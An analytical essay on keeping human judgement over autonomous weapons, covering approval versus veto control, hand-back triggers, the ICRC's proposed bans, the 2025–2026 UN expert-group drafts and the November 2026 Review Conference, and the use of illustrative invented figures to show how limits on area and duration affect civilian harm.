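When a human is what soldiers call "in the loop", the operator must approve each strike before the drone fires. Suppose a drone finds a vehicle and identifies it as an armoured personnel carrier. The operator checks the picture to see whether the vehicle is a wreck or its crew is surrendering. Software may draw the likely blast radius and count the people in view, but the operator has to consider who might be inside a nearby farmhouse and whether the carrier is worth the risk to them. After approving the strike, the operator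 may still be able to call it off as long as the radio link holds. Because a person has chosen the target, the drone is not, strictly speaking, operating as an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon calls such a weapon semi-autonomous.

With the operator "on the loop", the drone selects the carrier and attacks unless the operator stops it. It applies stored rules in place of the operator's judgement, such as holding fire if it detects more than two people within fifty metres. It then shows the operator the planned strike and perhaps a countdown. The operator can still notice washing on the line behind the farmhouse and veto the attack, but must do so before the countdown ends. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) notes that operators of some air defence systems may have only seconds, too little time to assess a target.

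When people are "off the loop", the commander sets the target profile, the area and the time limit beforehand, and the drone carries out every step alone. The commander has to judge the likely harm for the valley as a whole, perhaps without knowing that the farmhouse is occupied. Nobody can step in to stop the strike, so it will be called off only if the developers stored a condition that happens to fit the situation.

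An operator can prevent an attack under either approval or veto, but the two differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted, unsure or dealing with another drone, the strike goes ahead under a veto system but not under an approval system. A veto therefore suits a ship under missile attack, where delay could kill the crew and the targets have no people in them. It is poorly suited to the farmhouse, where the carrier will probably still be there in five minutes and an operator in doubt needs that time.

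The same machine can often work in any of these ways. Tan gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can recognise and track targets by themselves, and the company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must make the final decision to attack. The safeguard here is partly a rule about how to use the drone, and an army under pressure could change that rule much faster than it could redesign the drone.

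An operator's approval can also become outdated before the strike. American policy lets an operator approve a specific group of targets, such as a formation of tanks. Tan imagines a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for individual tanks, they are choosing targets that nobody has looked at since the formation broke up, and one of those tanks may now be beside a school. Tan finds that the policy does not settle whether the original approval still covers these targets.

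### When the weapon hands the decision back

A hand-back could deal with the scattered tanks, because the drones would stop and request a new decision when they no longer found the formation that the commander approved. It also lets one operator oversee several weapons, since each weapon handles the easy cases alone and refers the rest to the operator. Designers have to decide which conditions trigger a hand-back, what the weapon does while it waits, and what happens if nobody answers.

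Some triggers are easy for a machine to measure. A drone can compare its position with a stored boundary, detect the loss of its radio link, and measure its altitude, the light level and the time since launch. These triggers can also fail, for instance when an enemy sends false satellite navigation signals, but they do not require the software to interpret the scene below.

A trigger based on the presence of civilians is much harder to build because the drone has to recognise them first. It will miss a family inside a farmhouse and may mistake a farmer for a fighter. A more useful trigger would hand control back to the operator whenever the drone detects any person near the target, because detecting a human shape is easier than judging someone's status. This would produce many unnecessary requests on a battlefield full of soldiers, but it would work better for a weapon that targets empty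 vehicles or radar stations.

When a weapon loses its radio link, its operator cannot answer it, so the designers must choose whether it holds fire or carries on. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the choice with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report if the enemy becomes more likely to detect it, and to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. When dust makes the vehicle easier to see, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3%, and only informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a recommendation, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves the decision when the vehicle is already partway along.

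Hepworth and colleagues regard this as a success. They are right about an ambulance, because the soldier could die if it waited at the tree, and the detour is unlikely to hurt anyone else. A weapon that followed the same logic would attack first and get approval afterwards, when a wrong decision could no longer be reversed. The clause on time and area in Directive 3000.09 instead requires a weapon that cannot comply to stop or ask first.

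Holding fire whenever the link fails is the safer default for civilians, but it lets an enemy disable the weapon with a jammer, which is one of the things armies want autonomy to prevent. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 used a compromise. According to Tan, operators attacking Russian airfields chose the final targets on their screens, and the drones carried software that could adjust their flight path and complete the attack if the signal failed. This works best for a target like a parked bomber on a military airfield, where little is likely to change in the last seconds.

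### Mistakes the machine does not flag

The obvious approach is to have the drone attack when its software's confidence in an identification is at least, say, 95%, and otherwise refer the decision to the operator. This works only if the software's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong, which may not be true in unfamiliar conditions. Bode lists the inability to say "I don't know" among the typical traits of machine decision-making.

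Part of the reason is how many recognition networks calculate confidence. The network gives each possible label a raw score. The software then raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a network has labels only for tanks, army trucks and personnel carriers. A clear picture of an army truck might score 11 for tank, 15 for truck and 10 for carrier. A farm lorry, which resembles none of them closely, might score 1, 5 and 0. Both are labelled "army truck" with about 98% confidence, because only the gaps between the scores affect the percentages. The calculation therefore discards the lorry's low scores, which were a sign that it was unfamiliar.

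In the tests described earlier, Shaya's radar network mislabelled most vehicles of types it had never been shown from the test angle. Wrong labels alone do not prove that its confidence was high, and a strict confidence threshold might have caught some of them. The software that classified minivans declined to answer much more often when the pictures came from an unfamiliar source. A weapon may therefore flag some unfamiliar cases as doubtful, but it is not safe to assume that it will flag most of them.

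Engineers have several remedies. They can use test results to adjust the percentages, so that the software is right nine times in ten when it reports 90%, but the adjustment may not hold in a place unlike the test site. They can have the software check the raw scores as well as the percentages, which would catch the farm lorry in the example but not one that closely resembled an army truck. Or they can run several networks side by side and return control to the operator when the networks' answers differ, though networks trained on the same pictures may all give the same wrong answer.

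Shaya's proposed trigger, an unfamiliar viewing angle, seems more dependable than these. Developers could extend it to light, season, altitude and terrain by recording the conditions they had tested and having the drone hand control back to the operator outside them. But somebody has to think of each condition in advance, and the drone's instruments would miss some differences, such as shepherds carrying rifles in one valley but not in the last.

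More cautious triggers also produce more requests. If a drone examined 400 vehicles an hour and undecided cases rose as they did for minivans, from 2.4% to 25.0%, requests would rise from about ten an hour to a hundred. An operator who receives a hundred requests an hour from each of several drones cannot give each picture much thought. In a sufficiently unfamiliar place, a weapon with good triggers would refer nearly everything to the operator, and the army would lose most of the speed it bought the weapon for.

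### Four accounts of what the person is for

One view of the operator's purpose comes from the debate about "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 has promoted since 2013. In this view, people have three roles. They catch mistakes that could kill civilians. They bear criminal responsibility, which might otherwise fall on nobody if a weapon did something its commander neither intended nor foresaw. And they decide, as moral agents, whether to kill, because a machine cannot recognise its victim as a person.

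All three roles favour having a person choose or approve each target. Supporters of this account would accept only a veto for systems that just shoot down incoming missiles and shells. They would accept limits set beforehand, with no one watching, only if the area and time were so restricted that the choice of target could still be traced to a person. Britain's air force chose human targeting for practical reasons. An early version of its Brimstone missile searched for targets by itself, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the air force urgently requested a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

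An operator may fill one of the three roles without filling the others. An operator with ten seconds and poor information can hardly catch a mistake, but investigators will still find the operator's name on the approval. Bode uses the term "moral crumple zone" for this position, in which a person takes the blame for a decision they had little influence over. An army could satisfy the demand for a responsible person this way while doing almost nothing to protect civilians.

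Wood calls the operator a handler, by analogy with soldiers who work with combat assault dogs. Nobody can see exactly why a dog does what it does, and it may disobey, but a handler with long experience can work with it safely because they have learned what unsettles it and when to keep it on the leash. Wood wants handlers to work with an AI system from its training onwards and to try to make it fail, so that they learn its limits first-hand. An officer may order an attack, but the handler must judge whether using the system would be lawful in the circumstances and halt the strike if it would endanger civilians too much. The handler is also responsible for the system's mistakes.

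Wood acknowledges important differences between dogs and machines. A frightened dog makes a mistake in one place, whereas a fault in networked software can affect many weapons at once. Machines fail because of bad data, programming errors or enemy interference, and a single failure may reveal a defect in the whole system. Soldiers' attachment to machines is a further danger, since armies want machines to be expendable. Wood cites a soldier who ran about fifty metres under machine-gun fire to recover a bomb-disposal robot. Wood also doubts that a machine could show sincerity, as dogs can.

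The handler model partly addresses the mistakes a system makes with high confidence. A good handler knows that any system is unpredictable in a new environment, whatever confidence it reports, and so has reason not to launch it there or to insist on approving each strike. But the handler's intuition depends on observing the system. A dog's handler can see the dog and read its mood from its posture, but an operator cannot observe a drone beyond radio range. A software update may also change the drone's behaviour overnight without changing its appearance. Wood presents the model as a sketch and calls for research on real teams, so it is still unclear how reliable a handler's intuition about a weapon would be.

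Hepworth and colleagues think the demand for control is the problem. They propose "meaningful human command", based on mission command, in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and why but let them decide how. The commander would give a machine a purpose, limits and conditions for reporting back, and the machine would choose its own actions within them. The important human decision would therefore be made when giving the order rather than at the time of the strike. They argue that constant supervision slows decisions and needs a radio link that the enemy can attack, and that armies already assign responsibility through the chain of command.

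Mission command relies on subordinates who understand an order well enough to depart from its wording when circumstances change. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a commander can have confidence in a machine but not mutual trust with it. But they judge that five other principles of mission command, including understanding and disciplined initiative, can apply to machines in some form. Robert Bunker had earlier given an unqualified yes to only one of those five, the acceptance of risk. The change in assessment rests partly on the fictional ambulance, which is weak evidence about real machines and never has to decide whether to shoot anyone. A human lieutenant who finds civilians at the target can refuse to fire, and must by law refuse if the attack would be unlawful. A machine has no such duty, so the commander's order would have to provide for civilians the commander has not yet seen.

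Bode doubts that the roles of person and machine can be separated as neatly as these accounts suppose. British military guidance assigns tasks according to what people and machines each do best. Bode objects that this treats their strengths as fixed, when working together changes both. For example, people are bad at staying alert while monitoring a machine that is usually right, so having software keep watch and a person check it can create a weakness that neither had alone. Software that proposes targets also influences which possibilities a person considers. In Bode's view, agency, the capacity to decide and act, is spread across person and machine and arises from how they interact.

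An army therefore cannot predict how well a team will perform from a drone's test score and an operator's exam result. It has to test them together, using realistic images and under time pressure. Bode recommends that armed forces map where people and machines influence decisions and consider where to accept more machine influence, which may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets. But spreading agency between people and machines makes it harder for courts to identify the particular person they need to hold responsible. Bode recognises this problem and still wants people to keep a real capacity to decide.

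### The American targeting doctrine of April 2026

The choice between approval and veto is becoming a practical one for the United States. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces select targets. The document is not public, but Bloomberg News reviewed it, and NDTV carried the Bloomberg report. A new chapter on the future describes a change from current systems, in which a person initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

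The doctrine also urges caution about relying on AI output without human oversight. It says that decisions made with AI raise serious moral and legal dilemmas that require clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tools they use. The revision gives more attention to reducing harm to civilians.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This statement does not necessarily contradict the doctrine, because it describes present practice, while the chapter describes a possible future. But the word "critical" leaves unclear which decisions need a person, and a person who monitors actions that AI has initiated is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

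The growing number of weapons will add to the pressure for that change. Vincent reports that the mission of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command includes building affordable unmanned systems quickly and at scale. As the number of drones grows, approving every strike takes more operators. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI could propose targets faster than people can verify them. Because the doctrine is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether it guarantees the person monitoring an attack enough time to judge the target.

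## The case for fixed limits in international rules

An army that requires an operator to approve every strike can change its own doctrine so that the operator can only veto strikes, or has no say in them. It can just as easily enlarge the area in which a weapon may search for targets. Many governments, the ICRC and several campaign groups therefore want a treaty that sets some limits for all armies, so that commanders could choose the place and the mission only within those limits.

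Their legal argument builds on the ICRC's reading of the law, under which the commander must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful. The ICRC thinks this is possible only if strict constraints keep the number of possible outcomes small. A commander can go through the possibilities one by one before releasing an anti-ship weapon over an empty stretch of sea for an hour, but even the most careful commander cannot do so before releasing a vehicle-hunting drone over a province for a week.

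Existing law may already forbid that second attack, but supporters of a treaty worry that commanders will misjudge this under pressure and that each army will read the law in its own favour. Austria told other governments in September 2026 that the world needed to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

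### Controls on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sets out a framework for such limits that sorts controls by what they act on. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC produced the report after a workshop with military, legal and technical experts.

Controls on the weapon's use restrict its task, its types of target, where and how long it operates, and how much damage it can do. They also include fail-safe mechanisms and ways to switch it off. Under controls on the environment, the commander uses the weapon only where there are no civilians, or the army keeps civilians out while it is active. Controls through human-machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and step in.

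The time limit, the boundary and the target profile all control the drone that hunts armoured vehicles for thirty minutes inside a five-kilometre square, but they do not affect who is living there. To control that, the commander would have to choose a square that the villagers have left, or close the roads into it. If a family then drives home along a track that nobody closed, a supervisor watching the drone's pictures may see the car and call off the attack.

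Boulanin and colleagues recommend combining the three because each can make up for some of what the others miss. Under their legal test, the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in an attack and be able to limit them. A military can meet this test with different mixtures of the three. The supervisor of a ship's missile defence has only seconds to react, but the system fires at very distinctive objects, usually over open water. A drone over farmland would need much more supervision.

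The framework does not depend on any particular technology. A time limit applies in the same way to a simple homing missile and to a drone with a neural network, so a rule based on it would not become outdated when software changed. Boulanin and colleagues did not insist on a treaty, however, and thought the controls could also form the basis of shared standards or best practices.

### What the ICRC would ban

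In May 2021 the ICRC called for binding rules. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement to government experts in Geneva that August, sets out two bans, along with restrictions on all other autonomous weapons. The ICRC's 2025 position paper keeps the same structure.

One ban would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It is meant to prevent indiscriminate attacks, since nobody can direct a weapon at a military objective without knowing how it will behave. The clearest case is a weapon that goes on learning after activation, because it may no longer behave as it did when the army tested it. Few people dispute that case, and Wood also treats such weapons as a real difficulty. It will be harder to agree on what "sufficiently" means. A strict reading would ban most drones with image recognition, because nobody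 can read a target profile directly from the weights of a neural network. A looser reading would allow any drone that behaved steadily enough in tests.

The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ban proposed in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any other weapon whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine ban treaty. A soldier can surrender or fall wounded in the seconds before a strike, and the ICRC finds it difficult to envisage a realistic battle in which a weapon aimed at people would not create a serious risk of unlawful killing.

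The working paper gives two further reasons, which have less to do with battle. Police and security forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law lets them use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also get hold of them. A News reported that the UN human rights office raised the same danger before the November conference. Neither reason depends on how well a disciplined army would use the weapon, so Wood's argument about careful commanders does not rebut them.

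### What the other limits are meant to prevent

All remaining autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects are lawful targets only because of their location, their use or the enemy's plans for them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. A weapon activated while the soldiers were aboard could hit the bus after they had left.

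This limit would be demanding in wars against armed groups. Armies have plenty of tanks and radars, but an armed group may have little more than pickup trucks, rented houses and telephones, which are targets only because of how the group uses them. Together with the ban on targeting people, the limit would rule out most uses of autonomous weapons against such a group. Wood also recommends the most caution in these wars, so he and the ICRC are closer here than their positions on a treaty suggest. The limit would not protect people near a target, because a tank beside a school is still military by nature.

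Limits on duration and area address different gaps in what the commander knows. The longer a weapon is active, the more likely it is that civilians have arrived or a target's status has changed since the commander last had information. The larger the area, the more places the commander has to know about. The risks from duration and area also multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks, and that every square kilometre contains four civilian vehicles, which are replaced by new ones every hour. In an hour over 25 square kilometres, the drone would encounter 100 civilian vehicles and probably mistake one for a tank. In a day over 100 square kilometres, it would encounter 9,600 and mistake about 96.

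The limit on scale covers the number of strikes. If the drone in this example could attack only three times before receiving new orders, it could hit no more than three civilian vehicles on either mission. This cap works even if the commander's information about traffic is wrong or the drone's error rate is much higher than in tests. It also stops a fault from repeating many times before anyone notices. But three wrong strikes could still kill many people if one hit a crowded bus.

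The ICRC would also limit the situations of use, for example to places without civilians or civilian objects. This is its only limit aimed directly at proportionality. A machine cannot weigh civilian deaths against military gain, but it would not have to in a place without civilians. Finally, a person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to stop it in time, because the law requires attackers to call off an attack that has become unlawful. Where necessary, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

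The ICRC argues that these rules largely match what armed forces do now. According to its position paper, they typically use autonomous weapons only against missiles, radars and warships, and use most of them where there are no civilians or barriers keep civilians out. A human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC worries that armed forces are loosening these habits. In 2021 it already saw military interest in attacking more kinds of target over larger areas and longer periods, including in cities, with less supervision.

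Armies that already behave this way can do without a treaty only while their habits last, and those habits have partly reflected what the weapons could do. A close-in defence gun stays on its ship because it was built to defend it, but a cheap drone that recognises vehicles can fly into a town unless somebody decides to keep it out.

Some of the limits would be more fixed than others. The ban on targeting people and the restriction to objects that are military by nature would apply everywhere, regardless of the commander's judgment. The ICRC has not proposed a maximum area or duration, leaving those details to states. On time and area, its proposal therefore resembles the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which also leaves the figures to be settled case by case. However, the ICRC's version would bind every state that joined the treaty, and no defence ministry could rewrite it alone.

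### Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, makes demands much like the ICRC's. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

Human Rights Watch shares that position. Its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), asked for a ban on targeting people and for references to human rights law. The second request reflects a concern, which the ICRC shares, that the law of war applies only in armed conflict. Human rights law also covers a police force that wants armed drones at a border or a demonstration.

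Before the November conference, the campaign groups Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for negotiations on a binding agreement to finish within a year. They argued that armies were already testing and fielding these weapons and would find them harder to give up once they had built them into their plans. They also warned of biased algorithms and of unlawful killings for which nobody would be held responsible.

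"Meaningful control" can mean different things. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC told the experts in Geneva that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to have direct control over the weapon itself. On that reading, a commander can exercise control entirely before launch, by choosing a narrow target, a short time and an empty place. Someone who thinks a person must consider each victim would accept this when the targets are missiles or radar stations, but never when they are people.

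### Unreliability and principle

One reason for wanting people to keep these decisions is that present machines are not reliable enough. Another is that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however reliable it becomes. If engineers built a drone that recognised surrender, wounds and civilian status better than any soldier, concern about reliability would favour using it, but the objection in principle would still apply.

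The dispute between the American AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon illustrates the argument from unreliability. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. In a public statement in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the leading models were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the company had offered to help make them more reliable. His objection to these weapons would therefore disappear if the models improved enough.

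The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged this in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), but the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

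Those rulings dealt with how the government may treat a supplier and did not settle the question of reliability. But they show how little protection a contract offers. A government that dislikes one company's conditions can look for another company that sets none, whereas a treaty would apply regardless of who made the software.

The argument from principle does not depend on test results. In its 2021 statement, the ICRC objected that autonomous weapons risk replacing human decisions about life and death with sensors and software, which it finds most troubling when the target is a person. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, warned in the joint statement with Human Rights Watch that these weapons could change warfare in ways that undermine human dignity. Even if the imagined perfect drone killed only enemy soldiers, no person would have decided to kill any particular one of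 them.

This principle is not fully consistent with the ban its supporters want. The ICRC would let an autonomous weapon destroy a tank, and the tank usually has a crew. Nobody chose those soldiers individually either, and their deaths are just as foreseeable. Supporters can reply that the weapon responds to the tank and does not reduce a human being to sensor readings, but that difference will matter little to the crew. The distinction between people and objects is easier to defend on grounds of reliability, because machines recognise tanks far better than they recognise surrender.

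The kind of treaty a government should want depends on its reason for supporting limits. If the reason is that the weapons are unreliable, the treaty should provide for regular reviews and let states relax a limit when tests show that it is no longer needed. A ban based on principle should be permanent, and its supporters must accept that more people might some day die because of it, if machines came to make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Russia claimed in Geneva in September that these weapons already offer large advantages that can reduce harm, but it gave no figures.

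### Could a fixed limit cost lives?

Wood's headquarters example is a direct objection to fixed limits. The ICRC's rules would forbid using the drone, because it targets people and would enter a building where civilians work, but the commander could still lawfully drop the bomb. Dropping it would kill roughly twice as many civilians as using the drone, even though the rules are meant to protect them.

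The ICRC's ban would still let the commander use the drone under an operator's control, because it covers only weapons that select human targets on their own. The operator could fly the drone through the building and approve each shot, and would probably recognise a mop. The commander would have only the bomb when thick walls or jamming cut the radio link, or when there are too few operators. These are real problems, but they arise in far fewer cases than Wood's example suggests.

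A general rule also has to account for commanders who judge badly. Suppose that in ten attacks an autonomous drone replaces a bomb and saves four civilians each time. In thirty others, the commander overestimates the drone, and each attack kills two civilians who would otherwise have been unharmed. A ban would lead to forty more deaths in the first group and prevent sixty in the second, saving twenty lives overall. If the numbers of attacks were reversed, it would be much better to leave the choice to commanders. These figures are invented, and nobody has real ones. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, notes activists' claims that armies have used drones able to strike on their own, but only in select instances.

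The ICRC responds to this lack of evidence by pointing to earlier weapons bans. States banned certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding laser weapons in the 1990s before armies used them widely. They first tried restrictions and precautions for anti-personnel mines, and many agreed to a complete ban only after the mines had harmed civilians for decades. The ICRC considers early bans among the most effective. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because Wood argues that autonomous weapons would spare civilians and few people argued that about blinding lasers. The comparison is more persuasive about timing, since armies are reluctant to give up weapons they have already bought in large numbers.

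During the final week of the Geneva talks, some governments proposed that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. That is a sound objection to a rule that demands constant intervention, but not to limits on targets or area, which a missile defence system can easily satisfy.

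### From the December draft to the adopted report

Governments have discussed these limits in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 member states. From 2024 to 2026 the group met formally for thirty days to write elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding.

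The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025) combined prohibitions with practical measures. It prohibited using an autonomous weapon if the user could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires, which covers part of the ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons. It also listed measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control.

One measure would limit the scale of the operation, including "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". Another would "limit the operation of LAWS to a defined perimeter" and restrict the weapons to "military objects". The draft also called for ways to deactivate the weapon, and for a human decision before the system could significantly change its own mission parameters. It did not ban weapons that target people. Even this version set no maximum perimeter size or duration.

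A new draft followed in July 2026. In its August working paper, the ICRC objected that the group had removed the restriction to objects that are military by nature, which it said had been in the December clause on perimeter and military objects. Human Rights Watch's list of what remained on 1 September includes limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements, but no perimeter, so the defined perimeter had apparently been removed with the rest of that clause.

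When the experts met for their final week, from 31 August, the chair proposed further changes that also dropped the limit on the number of engagements. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. The ICRC argued that the limit gave users concrete guidance about scale and did not merely repeat the other limits. It also asked again for targets to be restricted to objects that are military by nature.

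The wording on duration and area had also become weaker. The ICRC observed that the clause now required only that users be able to limit both, not that they do so. Under that wording, an army could comply by buying a drone with an adjustable boundary, even if its commander then set the boundary around a whole province. Bangladesh warned that such phrasing risked turning safeguards into options. Canada, by contrast, did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, because the right ones depended on the circumstances.

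On 3 September the chair circulated another revision, which deleted a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. He explained that some governments rejected the word "shall" in it as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. According to the United Nations transcript, he described part of the paragraph on practical measures as essentially in line with the group's 2023 report. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the 2023 report recommended limits on types of target, duration and the scope of operations. The chair's summary of the main changes did not mention restoring the perimeter, the number of engagements or the restriction to objects that are military by nature.

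The group adopted its report by consensus late on 4 September. UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report defines lethal autonomous weapons and requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law. The December draft had said "human judgement and control". Israel had objected that this wording could suggest continuous human supervision of the weapon, and it welcomed the change. Italy noted that people may exercise this control directly or indirectly, so they can do so through settings chosen before launch.

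Governments that described the report a few days later disagreed about how much practical content was left. Italy pointed to measures that made control and human judgement concrete, while Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply them. France listed limits on a system changing its own mission parameters as missing. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. None of them quoted the clause on types of target, duration and area, so their accounts do not establish its final wording. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text.

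The definition may matter as much as the limits, because it determines which weapons they would apply to. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the report's adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished a category of targets, such as tanks in general, from a specific group that people have chosen, such as a particular formation. A weapon that picks its own targets within a category falls under the definition, but one sent against a chosen formation apparently may not. Tan's swarm of drones would be hard to classify, because people chose the tank formation, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive and the drones must find them.

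The report does not create new law. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that even the word "must" reflects only duties a state already has, and that "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard. An army that ignored a limit in the report would therefore break the law only if existing law contained that limit.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the convention's five-yearly Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. By early September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations before the conference began.

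The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a two-year mandate to draw up an instrument. Government experts will write it and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference's president expected the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

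Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Nakamitsu is right that the mandate goes beyond the previous one, which only allowed the experts to formulate elements of an instrument. But the group will still need consensus, so any one of the 128 members can block a limit it opposes. The perimeter, the number of engagements and the restriction to military objects all dropped out of the drafts while the same requirement applied.

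States that want firmer limits could negotiate them outside the convention. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote. Many of the same states banned anti-personnel mines through a separate treaty in 1997, after consensus talks under the convention had produced only restrictions. Russia, India and South Africa warned in September against moving the subject to another forum. A treaty made by a willing majority could ban targeting people and clearly restrict the types of target. It would not bind countries that refused to join, probably including the United States and Russia, which are both developing these weapons.

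## How far limits on place reduce the danger to civilians

A treaty that confined autonomous weapons to certain areas would keep them away from everyone outside those areas, but would not by itself protect the civilians inside. How well a limit on place protects civilians depends on whether the weapon stays within the boundary, how many civilians it encounters there and how often it mistakes them for targets.

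### Setting and enforcing a boundary

Military staff can set a boundary by entering the coordinates of an area's corners and the times when the weapon may start attacking and must stop. They can also mark places inside the area that it must not strike, such as schools and hospitals. Boulanin and colleagues describe limits that do not rely on such settings. Troops can fix the weapon in one spot, steer it by remote control so that only its choice of target is automatic, or switch it off by radio after a short time. The energy supply also limits how far a weapon can search. In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Cherry and Johnson list battery life, time and geography as possible restrictions.

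To obey a boundary set in software, a drone has to locate its target as well as itself. A drone just inside the edge may see a lorry a kilometre outside it. The software must calculate the lorry's position from the drone's position, height and camera angle, and an error in any of these carries over into the result. Suppose the commander sets a square five kilometres wide and the calculated position can be wrong by up to 300 metres. To be sure of attacking nothing outside the square, the drone must ignore everything that it calculates to be within 300 metres of the edge. That leaves a square 4.4 kilometres wide, with nearly a quarter less ground. A large warhead needs a wider margin, because its blast can cross the boundary even when the target is inside.

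If the weapon crosses the boundary, runs out of time or malfunctions, a fail-safe can make it stop, return to a chosen area or destroy itself. None of these responses is always safe. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, and a drone whose navigation has failed may be unable to return. A drone that destroys itself above a village may kill people there. Boulanin and colleagues say that users could adjust the fail-safe before launch. This would let the commander choose the response that suits the area where the weapon will operate.

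The ICRC wants a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism in any weapon that its user cannot monitor and stop, along with a backup that deactivates the weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose. But the ICRC does not think these devices alone satisfy the duty to take precautions. If a commander could feasibly use another weapon that lets a person intervene or allows time to warn residents, the law may require that weapon instead.

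A cap on the number of strikes is easier to enforce, because the weapon only has to count its attacks. A drone that destroys itself on impact can strike only once, though an army can launch hundreds of them.

### The same weapon in four areas

The figures in this example are invented. A weapon attacks every vehicle that fits its target profile, and the profile matches 90% of military vehicles and 1% of civilian ones. The table shows the expected number of strikes in four situations, each with 20 military vehicles.

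| Situation | Civilian vehicles | False-match rate | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly empty desert | 2 | 1% | 18 | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| Busy district | 2,000 | 1% | 18 | 20 | 53% |
| Smaller box within the district | 500 | 1% | 18 | 5 | 22% |
| Smaller box, unfamiliar conditions | 500 | 5% | 18 | 25 | 58% |

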